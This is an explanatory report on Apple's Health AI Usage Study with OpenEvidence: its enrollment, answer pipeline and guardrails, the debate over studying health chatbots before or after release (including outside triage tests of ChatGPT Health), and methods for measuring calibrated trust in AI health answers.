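# The Apple Health AI Usage Study: Design, Research Questions and Oversight

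## What the study is, how people join and what the app does

The Apple Health AI Usage Study examines how adults in the United States use artificial intelligence to answer their health questions, how much they trust the answers and how well they understand them. Apple runs it in collaboration with OpenEvidence, a company whose AI answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Participants take part virtually through an iPhone app that Apple designed for the study. They type in questions, read and rate the answers, and respond to surveys. Up to 200,000 people can join. The two companies announced the study on 15 November 2026 at HLTH, a health-industry conference in Las Vegas (Parduhn, 2026, *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app*). The study has no results yet.

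The app is built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. Patients already use such products to interpret symptoms and lab results, and some bring the answers to their appointments. Researchers have often assessed LLMs by how accurately they answer medical questions. Apple's study focuses more on how people interpret the answers, according to ICT&health's *Apple and OpenEvidence study AI's role in personal health* (2026), because even a scientifically accurate answer can mislead someone who misreads it or takes it as firmer advice than the evidence allows. Apple concedes in its announcement that consumer health tools built on LLMs sometimes give incomplete or unclear responses, and cites this as a reason for the study.

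The Apple Health AI Usage Study could be confused with the Apple Health Study, which Apple launched with Brigham and Women's Hospital in February 2025. Apple (2025) described the earlier study as research into how data from iPhones, watches and earphones can help predict, detect and manage health problems, including links such as the one between sleep and exercise. That study runs in Apple's general Research app, while the 2026 study has its own app and examines what people do with AI answers.

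### OpenEvidence and its share of the work

OpenEvidence makes a conversational tool for medical professionals. A doctor types a clinical question and gets a written answer with references to published research. Apple calls the platform "widely used by healthcare professionals" but doesn't give a number. It says the platform's sources include *Nature*, *The New England Journal of Medicine* and the American Medical Association's *JAMA*. Only health care professionals normally have full access, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026), and the answers are written in the language those professionals are used to. The study app gives ordinary readers material from this system.

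Broadly, OpenEvidence, described as a startup by Landi (2026) in *HLTH26*, supplies the underlying clinical AI. Apple supplies what it calls the research experience, which covers the app, the presentation of the answers and the collection of feedback. Apple gave no financial terms in its announcement, so it is unclear whether it pays OpenEvidence for the answers or OpenEvidence takes part for some other benefit. Apple also did not explain how OpenEvidence funds itself. Both points affect how much each company stands to gain from a favourable result.

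Apple says that it wants to inform the design of health AI "for Apple and the industry", and Parduhn notes that the company could use the findings in developing products. Apple has not said whether it will add AI answers to its Health app or to Siri, its voice assistant.

### The research questions

Apple opens its announcement with four subjects and adds two more further down. Put as questions, they are:

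- What leads people to trust an AI answer about their health?
- How good are the answers?
- Do people understand them?
- What everyday health actions do people take?
- If the app can draw on a person's own health data, do its answers become more relevant to that person, or easier to understand?
- Can health AI help people prepare for visits to their own doctors?

These topics fall short of a research protocol, which would normally name a main outcome, how it will be measured and, if the researchers want to show cause and effect, a comparison group. Apple's announcement includes none of these. The phrase "everyday health actions" is especially vague. ICT&health takes it to mean that Apple will examine whether the exchanges influence people's health-related behaviour, which could include anything from going for a walk to putting off an appointment. Apple has not said which actions it will count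 or whether it will learn about them from surveys, phone data or both.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, gives the argument behind the question about doctor visits in Apple's announcement. He contends that patients and clinicians are both turning to AI, but that different people build and test their tools separately. If both used versions of the same trustworthy tool, he expects, patients would arrive better prepared and have better conversations with their doctors. OpenEvidence is consistent with this idea because doctors already use it. But the study as Apple has described it enrolls only patients. Apple mentions no plan to recruit their doctors or record what happens during visits, so the evidence on this point will presumably come from participants' own accounts.

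### Joining

Apple requires participants to be 21 or older, to be in the United States, and to own an iPhone 15 Pro or a later model that supports Apple Intelligence, running iOS 26 or later. Apple Intelligence is Apple's set of AI features, some of which run on the phone itself and need a recent chip.

Some reports misstate which iPhones qualify. For example, Technopolis News' *Apple partners with OpenEvidence to study AI health answers* (2026) gives the requirement as an iPhone 15 or newer with Apple Intelligence enabled. Only the Pro models of the iPhone 15 can run Apple Intelligence, so owners of the standard iPhone 15 cannot take part. The article also gives the age limit as "over 21", but Apple accepts people who are exactly 21.

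The app takes text prompts and does not integrate with Siri or Apple Intelligence, according to Inquisitr's *Apple seeks up to 200,000 U.S. participants for AI health study* (2026), which cites the technology site The Verge. In the same report, Apple says the iPhone processes each question before anything goes to OpenEvidence. The likeliest reason the study requires such a phone is that this processing uses an AI model on the phone and needs the newer hardware, even though participants never see an Apple Intelligence feature. Apple has not confirmed this explanation.

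People who meet the conditions first download the study app from the App Store. Apple invites them to use the app to learn about the study before deciding whether to enroll. Those who go ahead read what the research involves, give informed consent and answer questions about themselves. According to Inquisitr, the app asks for details including age and education.

Participants can also choose whether to share data from HealthKit, the software that lets iPhone apps read health measurements and records on the phone. Apple's *Health App & Privacy* explains that the phone's Health app gathers data from watches and other devices, other apps and health records. Other apps can read only the data the owner permits them to. For the study, Apple gives resting heart rate, activity, sleep and lab results as examples of what a participant might share.

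Apple says participants control whether they share data and whether they answer surveys, so the records will differ a great deal from person to person. One participant may share years of heart-rate readings and answer every survey, while another may ask three questions in the first week and share nothing else.

Apple says the study is open to "up to" 200,000 eligible people, so that number is a maximum. Landi writes of plans to recruit 200,000, which makes it sound like a target.

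Apple's announcement gives no duration and no closing date for enrollment, so the study's length is less certain than most of the coverage suggests. Technopolis News reports that Apple plans to run it for more than 12 months, and AppleInsider's *New Apple health study wants to find out how much you trust* (2026) calls it "year-long". A year or slightly more is a fair working assumption, but neither report makes clear whether that is how long each person takes part or how long the whole project runs. Those periods could differ greatly because enrollment is spread over months. The survey schedule is also unclear. Technopolis News describes the surveys as monthly, while ABC News calls them "occasional".

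### One question, from the keyboard to the rating

ABC News gives the example of a person who wants to improve their resting heart rate, the number of heartbeats per minute when the body is at rest. For most people, this means lowering it, and the usual advice is regular aerobic exercise. Apple has not published a diagram of how the app handles such a question. The steps below combine Apple's statements with details from reporters, and the order of some steps is a reconstruction.

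The participant types a question or dictates it through the phone's keyboard. Screenshots in GadgetBond's *Apple launches Health AI Study with OpenEvidence* (2026) also show a set of suggested questions. The iPhone then removes identifying details from the text and sends the rest to OpenEvidence.

ABC News and Apple describe different processes by which OpenEvidence's system produces answers. ABC News reports that the tool "is trained on sources like medical journals", while Apple says that it "generates answers using medical information from established sources".

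Before anyone asks a model a question, developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that text well. Information from any one journal article ends up spread across billions of parameters and mixed with everything else. The model can then write a fluent paragraph about exercise and heart rate, but it cannot reliably identify the article the paragraph is based on, and when a user asks for a reference it may produce one that does not exist. Trials published after training ended are not included.

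The other process starts after the question arrives. Software searches a collection of documents, picks out passages that seem relevant, and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes a grounded answer, which draws on those passages rather than on its training alone and links each reference to its source so readers can check it. Engineers call this process retrieval-augmented generation. The developer can add a new trial to the collection the day it comes out, without retraining the model.

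Apple's wording and its promise of "linked, peer-reviewed clinical citations that ground each response" fit the second process much better. Training alone would not explain the citations, though ABC News need not be wrong, since every LLM is trained and OpenEvidence may well have used journal text to train its own. ABC also reports that OpenEvidence draws on journals that other AI systems may not be able to use. A tool that can search the full text of an article has more to work with than one limited to the abstract.

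Grounding reduces one kind of error but leaves others. The search may miss the most relevant study or return an outdated one. The model may misstate a retrieved passage, or report a study correctly but apply it to the wrong person. For example, it may cite a real trial of endurance training in healthy young men to a 70-year-old on heart medication. The link will work, but the trial is of little use for judging how that person can exercise safely.

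Apple has not described the search in detail. The three journals it names are examples, and one of them, *Nature*, is a general science journal that rarely publishes treatment advice, so the unnamed sources probably matter more for an everyday question about heart rate. Apple has not said how the system weighs a large trial against a small one, whether it includes treatment guidelines from doctors' organisations, or what the app does when the search finds nothing useful. ABC News reports Apple as saying that the app will answer "only using trusted medical research", but the announcement's wording is weaker and does not rule out an answer that draws partly on the model's training.

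OpenEvidence returns answers suited to clinicians, and Apple, according to ABC News, uses its own technology to make them easy to understand. On heart rate, a reply for doctors might discuss vagal tone and the effect of beta-blockers, while the app's version would have to explain that fitter people's hearts tend to beat more slowly at rest and that some medicines also slow the heart. How Apple does this is one of the larger gaps in the public account. A second language model may rewrite OpenEvidence's text, on the phone or on a server, or Apple may instead instruct OpenEvidence's model to write simply from the start. The difference matters for accuracy because the citations support the sentences that OpenEvidence's system wrote. If another model then shortens those sentences, it can drop a qualification such as "in adults without heart disease", and the reader will see a reliable journal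 cited for a claim that the journal does not quite make. Apple has not said whether anything checks the final wording against the sources.

If the participant has agreed to share HealthKit data, the answer can also take account of their own readings. In ABC's example they would get advice based on their measurements instead of general recommendations, and one of GadgetBond's screenshots shows an AI-generated summary of a person's health metrics. Apple has not said at what stage the data is added. If a participant's resting heart rate has climbed from 62 to 78 over two months, for example, and Apple's software sends the increase to OpenEvidence with the question, OpenEvidence's system can look for research on rising heart rates, and the medical substance of the answer may change. If Apple's software adds the figures afterwards, the participant gets the same general advice with their own numbers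 beside it. Both answers would be personalised, but a finding that personal data made answers more relevant would mean something different in each case, so readers of the results will need to know which method Apple used.

### The guardrail

The app has what Apple calls safety guardrails, "intended to detect certain concerning questions" and to suggest that the participant follow up with a provider (a doctor or other clinician) or with other resources. They are meant for cases such as the participant with the rising heart rate mentioning that they have also started to faint.

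The app's guardrail responds to certain questions with a suggestion, but Apple has not listed those questions. Technopolis News reports that the app will direct users to specific providers when a question concerns a medical issue. Apple promises no such referral, and nearly every question in a health study concerns a medical issue in some sense. Inquisitr reports that the study offers no live medical monitoring, and Apple says in a footnote to its announcement that the app is not meant to diagnose or treat anything or to replace a professional's advice.

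A check like this can miss a dangerous question because the person phrased it mildly, or raise the alarm so often that people learn to ignore it. Reducing one failure usually makes the other more likely, and Apple has not said how it balanced them or tested the result. It is also unclear whether the app still answers a question that sets off the guardrail or shows only the suggestion to seek help. The check may cover only the question, or also the participant's shared measurements, in which case a resting heart rate of 140 could trigger it even when the question sounds harmless. If the software checks each message separately rather than the conversation as a whole, it could miss a concern that emerges only over several messages.

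Once an answer appears, participants can open its citations, add a comment and rate it on criteria that, according to Inquisitr, include accuracy and relevance. These ratings and the surveys are the study's main known sources of evidence about trust.

### The model that Apple has not named

Apple did not say in its announcement which language model writes the answers. It credits OpenEvidence with the "medically grounded AI technology", which could mean a model that OpenEvidence trained, one that it licenses from a larger developer, or several models that handle different parts of the job. If Apple's plain-language step uses a separate model, Apple has not identified it either.

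This may matter little to participants, but it matters a good deal for interpreting the results. Language models differ in how often they make mistakes and how confident they sound, and both are likely to affect the trust that the study sets out to explain. OpenEvidence would ordinarily replace or adjust its model several times over a study of a year or more, so people who joined in November 2026 and people who joined the following summer would be rating different systems under the same name. Apple could keep the same model throughout the study, which would keep the ratings comparable but leave participants with an ageing tool. It could also allow updates and record which version produced each answer, so that analysts can separate a change in people's trust from a change in the software. The announcement does not indicate which approach Apple has taken.

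## Should health AI be studied before it is released?

Apple is studying how people use a health chatbot before saying whether it will offer one as a product. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a health product with safeguards in January 2026 and set out to improve it as people used it. A more sceptical view is that a company cannot neutrally study something it may later sell, however carefully it designs the study.

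People already ask chatbots about their health, whatever companies decide about releasing health AI. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients on when to seek care, cites a poll by the health policy organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. A poor answer could lead them to make an unnecessary appointment or miss one they need.

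### Research before a product

Sumbul Desai is a physician and vice president of Health and Fitness at Apple, the company running the study. In Apple's announcement, she calls a dedicated study "the most thoughtful way" to learn how people engage with, understand and judge health AI. She told ABC News that clear, medically grounded information can help people arrive at appointments better prepared, and that rigorous study is essential if AI is to be "a bridge, not a barrier, to better care".

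Robert Wachter, a San Francisco physician, wants patients and doctors to use versions of the same tool, and wants researchers to study what works as companies connect those versions. He is arguing for shared tools as much as for studying them, and Apple's product is not the only one that fits, since OpenAI also offers a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. Shared tools also carry a risk, because if a patient's app and a doctor's app make the same mistake, the doctor may be less likely to catch it. Apple did not say in its announcement whether Wachter has a role in the study or a financial tie to either company.

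John Brownstein, a Harvard Medical School professor and ABC News contributor, told the network that "accurate answers aren't always useful". He said confusing or incomplete information can falsely reassure people or delay their care. He wants researchers to find out whether people understand the answers, trust them appropriately and make better decisions. In support, ABC News cites an Oxford trial in which people using chatbots did far worse than the chatbots did on their own. The article mentions no tie between Brownstein and Apple or OpenEvidence.

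None of the three says in these remarks that companies should keep health chatbots off the market until studies are finished. Apple's study gives a working chatbot to as many as 200,000 people. The main differences from an ordinary launch are that Apple limits the number of users, asks for their consent and can question them about what they understood. The questioning matters because someone a chatbot has wrongly reassured may never type anything that reveals the mistake. But the study will probably take a year or more, and millions of people will use other chatbots in the meantime.

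### Release with safeguards, then learn from use

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space inside ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Users could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, then ask about test results, diet or insurance, or prepare for an appointment. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI says it keeps health conversations apart from other chats, gives them extra encryption and does not train its foundation models on them. The company had worked for two years with more than 260 physicians, whose feedback influenced how urgently the product encourages people to see a clinician. It tested the underlying model on HealthBench, its own assessment, which scores answers against criteria written by physicians. Like Apple, OpenAI says its product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

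OpenAI released its product in stages. It began with a waiting list and a small group of early users, and expected to open the product to everyone within weeks. It began the rollout to all US adults on 23 July, more than six months later. Both companies therefore started with volunteers, but Apple enrolls its volunteers in a research study, while OpenAI gave its early users access to a product under development.

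OpenAI's case for not waiting longer rests partly on how many people already ask ChatGPT about health. When it launched ChatGPT Health, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and by July its figure was more than 300 million. Both figures cover ChatGPT as a whole, not ChatGPT Health. Most of these people would presumably have kept asking if OpenAI had delayed ChatGPT Health, but without being able to connect their records and without the added privacy protections.

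The other part of the case is access to care. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, which the company defines as 8am to 5pm. Over four weeks in late 2025, people in US "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, sent over 580,000 healthcare messages a week. These figures don't measure whether the answers helped or whether the person could have phoned a nurse instead. Someone an hour from a hospital can benefit more from good advice, but can also be harmed more if a chatbot wrongly tells them to wait.

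OpenAI has learned things from people's use of ChatGPT that a study might have missed. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), people with early access held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated health space. Someone looking for recipes, for instance, might ask about a food allergy. OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT use connected health information in any conversation, with permission. Apple's study also uses a separate app, so it may miss many of these questions.

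OpenAI also monitors live conversations for possible factual errors. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health responses with at least one flagged problem fell by 71% in two months, but the improvement is hard to judge without the starting share, which the paper does not give. With billions of health messages a week, an error rate of one in a thousand would still produce millions of faulty responses. Checking for factual errors also does not show whether readers understood the responses.

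If a company finds errors in a health AI only after release, they may already have harmed users. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (July 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence and failed to protect people who seek health advice. The alleged harm is the kind that supporters of more research before release want to prevent.

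### What outside tests of ChatGPT Health found

The best-known outside test covered triage, the judgment of how urgently a person needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health between 9 and 11 January, days after its launch. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier such as poor insurance, and whether the message included a misleading remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. This produced 960 responses.

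ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency each time. Three physicians had set the correct level using clinical guidelines. The results below are for the half of the cases that had a single correct level.

| Correct advice | Cases | Responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
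| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

In 33 of 64 emergency responses (51.6%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. This became the study's headline result, but the 64 responses covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta, none of the product's 128 responses understated the urgency. The results therefore suggest that it has trouble with emergencies that are still developing, not that it misses half of all emergencies.

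ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses when a fictional patient described thoughts of overdosing, but in none when the researchers added normal test results to the same case. Across the whole study, however, test results and other measurements raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Extra data can therefore improve the advice in general while a safety feature fails in a particular case. Because Apple plans to let participants share health data, it would need to test its guardrail both with and without that data.

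OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The researchers did require ChatGPT Health to choose from four options after a single message, without asking questions. They still consider their test lenient, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined this dispute by giving the same cases to six other AI models. On the four emergency cases, the models advised too little urgency in 17% of responses under the original format. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. It fell to 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a single letter. Every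 free answer counted as an error had recommended same-day care, which the four-level scale could only record as "within 24–48 hours".

An earlier experiment by the same team, using its own asthma case, had the opposite result. Three models almost always failed when they had to pick a letter but recommended emergency care every time when they answered in their own words. OpenAI is right that the format matters, but a more natural format does not reliably produce better scores. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, so the team could not test it, and its error rate in ordinary conversation remains unknown.

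OpenAI has also changed its models since January. The respiratory study *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that ChatGPT-5.5 advised too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for xAI's Grok 4.1. The study used different cases from the January test, so comparing the two results does not show how much ChatGPT has improved.

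Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that before health chatbots are widely released, outside tests should at least show that they are safe in emergencies. They suggest that regulators may need to require safety evaluations like those for medical devices. OpenAI argues in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* that evidence on every potential disease is neither feasible nor necessary for AI medical devices. A regulator could take a middle course by requiring tests on a limited set of dangerous conditions. However, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health To Connect Medical Records, Wellness Apps* reports that Marty Makary, the head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said in January that the agency would limit regulation of software that supports healthy lifestyles. He has also said that ChatGPT should be promoted, while warning about major safety concerns.

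Apple's study cannot replace tests of this kind. Volunteers asking everyday questions will probably describe few emergencies, and researchers cannot easily tell how many dangerous cases the app has missed. Apple reports no triage test of the study app in its announcement.

### Can a company study a product it may sell?

A company that studies its own product could make it look better than it is, even if its researchers believe in the work and falsify nothing. The company chooses what to measure and, unless it commits itself in advance, what to publish. It could, for example, ask whether people liked the answers but never check whether they acted on them safely.

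Apple has an interest in findings that will inform its own designs, and it has reportedly wanted a health AI product for years. In *Apple is working on an AI health coach*, Gurman (2023) described plans for a service that would also track users' emotions. The later version, code-named Project Mulberry, was to include an AI agent trained on data from physicians Apple had hired, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly scales back plans for AI-powered health coach*.

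Apple scaled the project back in early 2026, according to The Star's *Apple is scaling back plans for new AI-based health coach service* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The company had already postponed the launch more than once. Eddy Cue, who had taken charge of Apple's health division, thought the plan fell short of what rivals such as Oura and Whoop offered and told colleagues that Apple needed to move faster. Apple decided to release some of the planned features one at a time in its Health app and was still working on a chatbot for questions about users' well-being. Apple declined to comment.

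The same report says the health coach had been a top priority for Desai. If so, Desai, who now presents the study as the most thoughtful approach, had worked for years on a product that the study's findings could help revive. The reported reasons for scaling back the coach were also about competition, so they offer little support for the idea that Apple was waiting for better evidence. None of this shows that Apple designed the study to support a particular product, and the study uses OpenEvidence, while the chatbot in the report used Apple's own search technology.

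A good result could help OpenEvidence, whose usual customers are health professionals, enter the consumer market or win further work from Apple. Apple says that nobody will use study data to train AI models, but OpenEvidence could still gain from learning which answers people found confusing, if Apple shares that information.

Apple also has good reasons to want honest results. If people misunderstand the AI's answers, Apple is better off finding out before it builds the AI into a product for everyone with an iPhone. But Apple could find this out without publishing the results.

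OpenAI has the same conflict of interest when it grades its models on its own benchmark or reports figures from its own monitors. But because OpenAI released its product, outside researchers could test it within days. Apple's announcement mentions no separate access for outside testers, and researchers who joined the study to test the AI with invented patients would contaminate its data.

People who favour a study expect it to show when users trust an answer too much or misread it, but ratings and surveys may not capture either. Any assessment of the answers' quality depends on the assessors and the standard they use. Even 200,000 volunteers with recent iPhones may differ from the people who most need help, and some people will hesitate to share their health data with two companies. Much of the doubt about Apple's neutrality concerns who outside the company can check the plan, protect participants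 and see the results.

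## How the study can measure trust

Trust is first on Apple's list of what the study will examine, but the company has not published a definition of trust or the questions it will ask. The known sources of evidence are surveys, whose frequency is still unclear, and participants' ratings of individual answers.

A rating applies to one answer, and the participant presumably gives it soon after reading, while a survey covers weeks of use. Someone who asked eleven questions about sleep and one about chest pain might say in a survey that they trust the app, but researchers could not tell from this whether that person believed the answer about chest pain. However, Apple can use a survey to ask what people did after reading an answer, which they don't yet know when they rate it.

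The rating criteria reportedly include accuracy and relevance. An accuracy rating comes close to a statement of trust, because a participant who marks an answer as accurate presumably believes it. A participant may find an answer about heart medication entirely relevant and still want to hear it from a doctor, so relevance ratings are a poorer measure of trust.

### What people say and what they do

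Ratings and surveys measure stated trust, which is how much confidence people say they have in an answer. Their behaviour may not match what they say. A participant may give exercise advice the top rating and never exercise, or rate an answer poorly and still cancel an appointment because of it.

Researchers can also infer trust from behaviour, such as whether participants follow advice, return to the app or open the linked citations. But phones record little about whether people follow most health advice. If a participant who shares activity data takes up running after asking about their resting heart rate, Apple could see the change but not whether the answer caused it. If a participant decides not to call a doctor, Apple will probably learn of it only by asking.

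People may return to the app more for convenience than out of trust. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of voice design in AI self-diagnosis, cites research by Yu and Chen in which older adults' intention to use a healthcare chatbot depended on how useful and easy to use they expected it to be, and on social influence. A person can find a chatbot useful and easy to use without believing everything it produces.

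Opening a citation is also an ambiguous sign of trust, since a reader may do it out of interest or because the answer looks wrong. Apple has not said whether the app records participants opening citations.

### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust is high when an answer is right and low when it is wrong, so it reflects whether the answer deserved to be trusted. Stated trust and behaviour do not show this. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), an evaluation of AI answers for people managing type 2 diabetes, describes calibrated trust as a state in which users neither dismiss AI advice outright nor accept it uncritically.

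Suppose two groups of participants each read the same 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Group A trusts 85% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. Group B trusts 92% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers trusted, out of 900 | 765 | 828 |
| Wrong answers trusted, out of 100 | 85 | 22 |
| All answers trusted, out of 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 850 (85%) |
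| Right answers not trusted | 135 | 72 |

Group A is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. It accepts almost four times as many wrong answers as Group B and rejects nearly twice as many right ones. The two groups would still look identical if Apple published only the overall trust score.

To tell the groups apart, Apple needs an independent judgment of each answer to compare with the participant's rating. Participants can't supply that judgment themselves. *What's the Difference?* explains that people without medical training have little independent basis for checking a recommendation, because they have not learned to interpret symptoms or compare possible diagnoses. Group A might well give the wrong answers the highest accuracy ratings.

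If 200,000 participants asked five questions each, clinicians could hardly review all million answers. A sample would be enough, but it should be random. Reviewing only the answers that participants rated poorly would be less work, but it would miss the errors that people believed, which are the most likely to hurt someone.

The sample also has to contain enough wrong answers. In the example, reviewers who checked 1,000 answers would find 100 errors, and their estimate that Group B trusts 22% of wrong answers would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If only 2% of the answers were wrong, they would find 20 errors and the margin would be about 18 points, so Apple has to check more answers as the app improves to find out whether people notice its mistakes.

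Reviewers would also need the exact wording the participant saw. According to Technopolis News, Apple says OpenEvidence deletes each query and response within 24 hours, so Apple would have to keep its own copy.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical reasoning in commercial AI models, shows how such a comparison could work on a small scale. Three models answered posts from r/AskDocs, an online forum for medical questions, and the researchers surveyed physicians and laypeople about the responses. Laypeople judged, among other things, whether the advice gave clear steps they could take. Clear advice can still be wrong, so the answers to look for are those that physicians found faulty even though laypeople found them clear.

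Apple would need to ask its reviewers whether an answer is correct as well as whether they trust it. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) describes a study by Van Bulck and Moons in which experts considered ChatGPT's health advice trustworthy, partly because it was easy to understand and tended to refer patients to specialists. Some of the experts also criticised it for leaving out information. Professionals can therefore trust an answer because it is clear and cautious, even when it omits something the patient needs.

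### Trust in wrong answers

Real readers can behave much like Group A. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 300 people without medical expertise to evaluate answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some answers, and a language model had written the rest. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy.

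The participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the AI's. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors', and were about as willing to follow them.

The experiment could measure this because the researchers knew which answers were poor before anyone rated them. But its readers judged answers to other people's questions, and the language model was several generations older than today's. Apple's participants will mostly ask about their own health. This may make them read more carefully, or a frightened person may accept the first reassuring sentence. Apple's study could provide better evidence than the experiment did, as long as someone checks the answers.

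Trust also depends on who readers think wrote the text. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people identical advice and attributed it to a physician, an AI system or a physician working with AI. When people believed AI was involved, even alongside a physician, they rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it.

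*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) mislabelled some human-written texts as AI and some AI-written texts as human, to separate the effect of the author from that of the label. People trusted AI-written texts more than human-written ones, but they also trusted texts more when the label said human. They seem to have liked how AI writes but disliked the idea of taking its advice.

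In the same study, 142 people explained their views, and their reasons fit this pattern. Many cited professionals' years of education and experience with real cases, which they felt AI could not replace. One wrote that AI "doesn't know the difference between good or bad quality". Others found AI's information simpler and better structured than a professional's, and its objective tone increased their trust. These reasons concern AI in general or the style of the text, and a well-structured, objective-sounding answer can still be wrong.

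Everyone in Apple's study knows that AI writes the answers, so that knowledge cannot explain why they trust one answer more than another. It may lower all the ratings, though, and the effect may fade as people get used to the app. If average trust rises over a year, the answers may have improved, participants may have become more comfortable with AI, or the sceptics may have dropped out.

*Between Knowledge and Care* describes a "fluency illusion", in which people can mistake well-written text for sound medical advice. One physician in the study warned that an answer may sound professional but lack "the context that makes an answer safe". Apple's effort to put clinical material into plain language could help people understand good answers, but it could also make bad ones more convincing.

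### Do citations raise trust by themselves?

Physicians in the diabetes study objected that they could not trace AI answers to their sources. The study app's linked citations address that complaint. A reader who opens one may find that the article does not support the answer, but the citations may also reassure people who never open them.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. They showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers more when citations were present, even random ones. They trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. If Apple records how often people open citations, it should not count each opening as a sign of trust.

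*Search Arena* (2025), by Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, reports a similar finding. It collected more than 24,000 conversations in which people compared AI systems that search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. Neither project focused on health, where readers may have more reason to check sources but often find them harder to read.

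The medical evidence on trust comes from doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 case decisions, first unaided and then with an AI model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and they changed their decisions for the better nearly five times as often as for the worse.

The researchers then looked separately at two situations. When a physician had been wrong and the AI was right, the physician adopted the advice 64.3% of the time. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician resisted the advice 64.6% of the time. Both figures changed sharply depending on whether the advice came with a supporting citation:

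| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after being wrong | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted incorrect advice after being right | 92% | 35% |

When the AI was wrong, physicians gave up a correct answer in about two-thirds of cases with a supporting citation, compared with 8% without one. This resembles a move from Group B towards Group A, because citations were associated with greater acceptance of both good and bad advice.

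The citations may not have caused all of this difference. Physicians judged which citations supported the advice, and someone who already finds advice convincing may be more likely to think a citation supports it. The overall estimate for resisting bad advice is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.0% to 78.4%. Still, most of Apple's participants will be less able than physicians to spot a bad recommendation that comes with a good reference, although some may ignore references altogether.

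The researchers could measure the AI's influence because they knew what each physician thought beforehand. Apple could do the same by asking participants what they believe or plan to do before showing them an answer, then asking again afterwards. This would reveal when someone who planned to see a doctor changed their mind after a wrong answer, which a high rating alone would not show. The extra question might irritate people or make them read more critically than usual, so Apple would do better to ask only a random fraction of participants.

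### What polls can add

Polls on trust in health AI give different impressions depending on the question. In a 2024 poll by KFF, 56% of people who used AI were not confident that health information from chatbots was accurate. In an April 2025 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 63% of respondents considered AI-generated health information somewhat or very reliable.

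Opinion may have improved between the two polls, but people can also call information "somewhat reliable" without feeling confident in it. Both polls are old by the standards of AI, and much of the newer polling measures use rather than trust. ABC News cites a Pew Research Center figure that 35% of US adults use AI chatbots. Some of those users may distrust the answers and check them elsewhere.

HLTH (2026), the organisation behind the conference where Apple announced its study, summarises a consumer survey that found AI users more willing to share health data with technology companies. It also describes "healthcare superusers", who track an average of four health measurements and often do detailed research before appointments. They seem especially likely to join Apple's study. If they do, participants may start out trusting health AI more than the public does, so a high average trust score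 would not show that the study app had increased their trust.

Poll respondents also give an opinion of AI in general, while participants in Apple's study rate a particular answer. The labelling experiments suggest that a person can be wary of AI and still believe a well-written answer.

### The Apple and journal names

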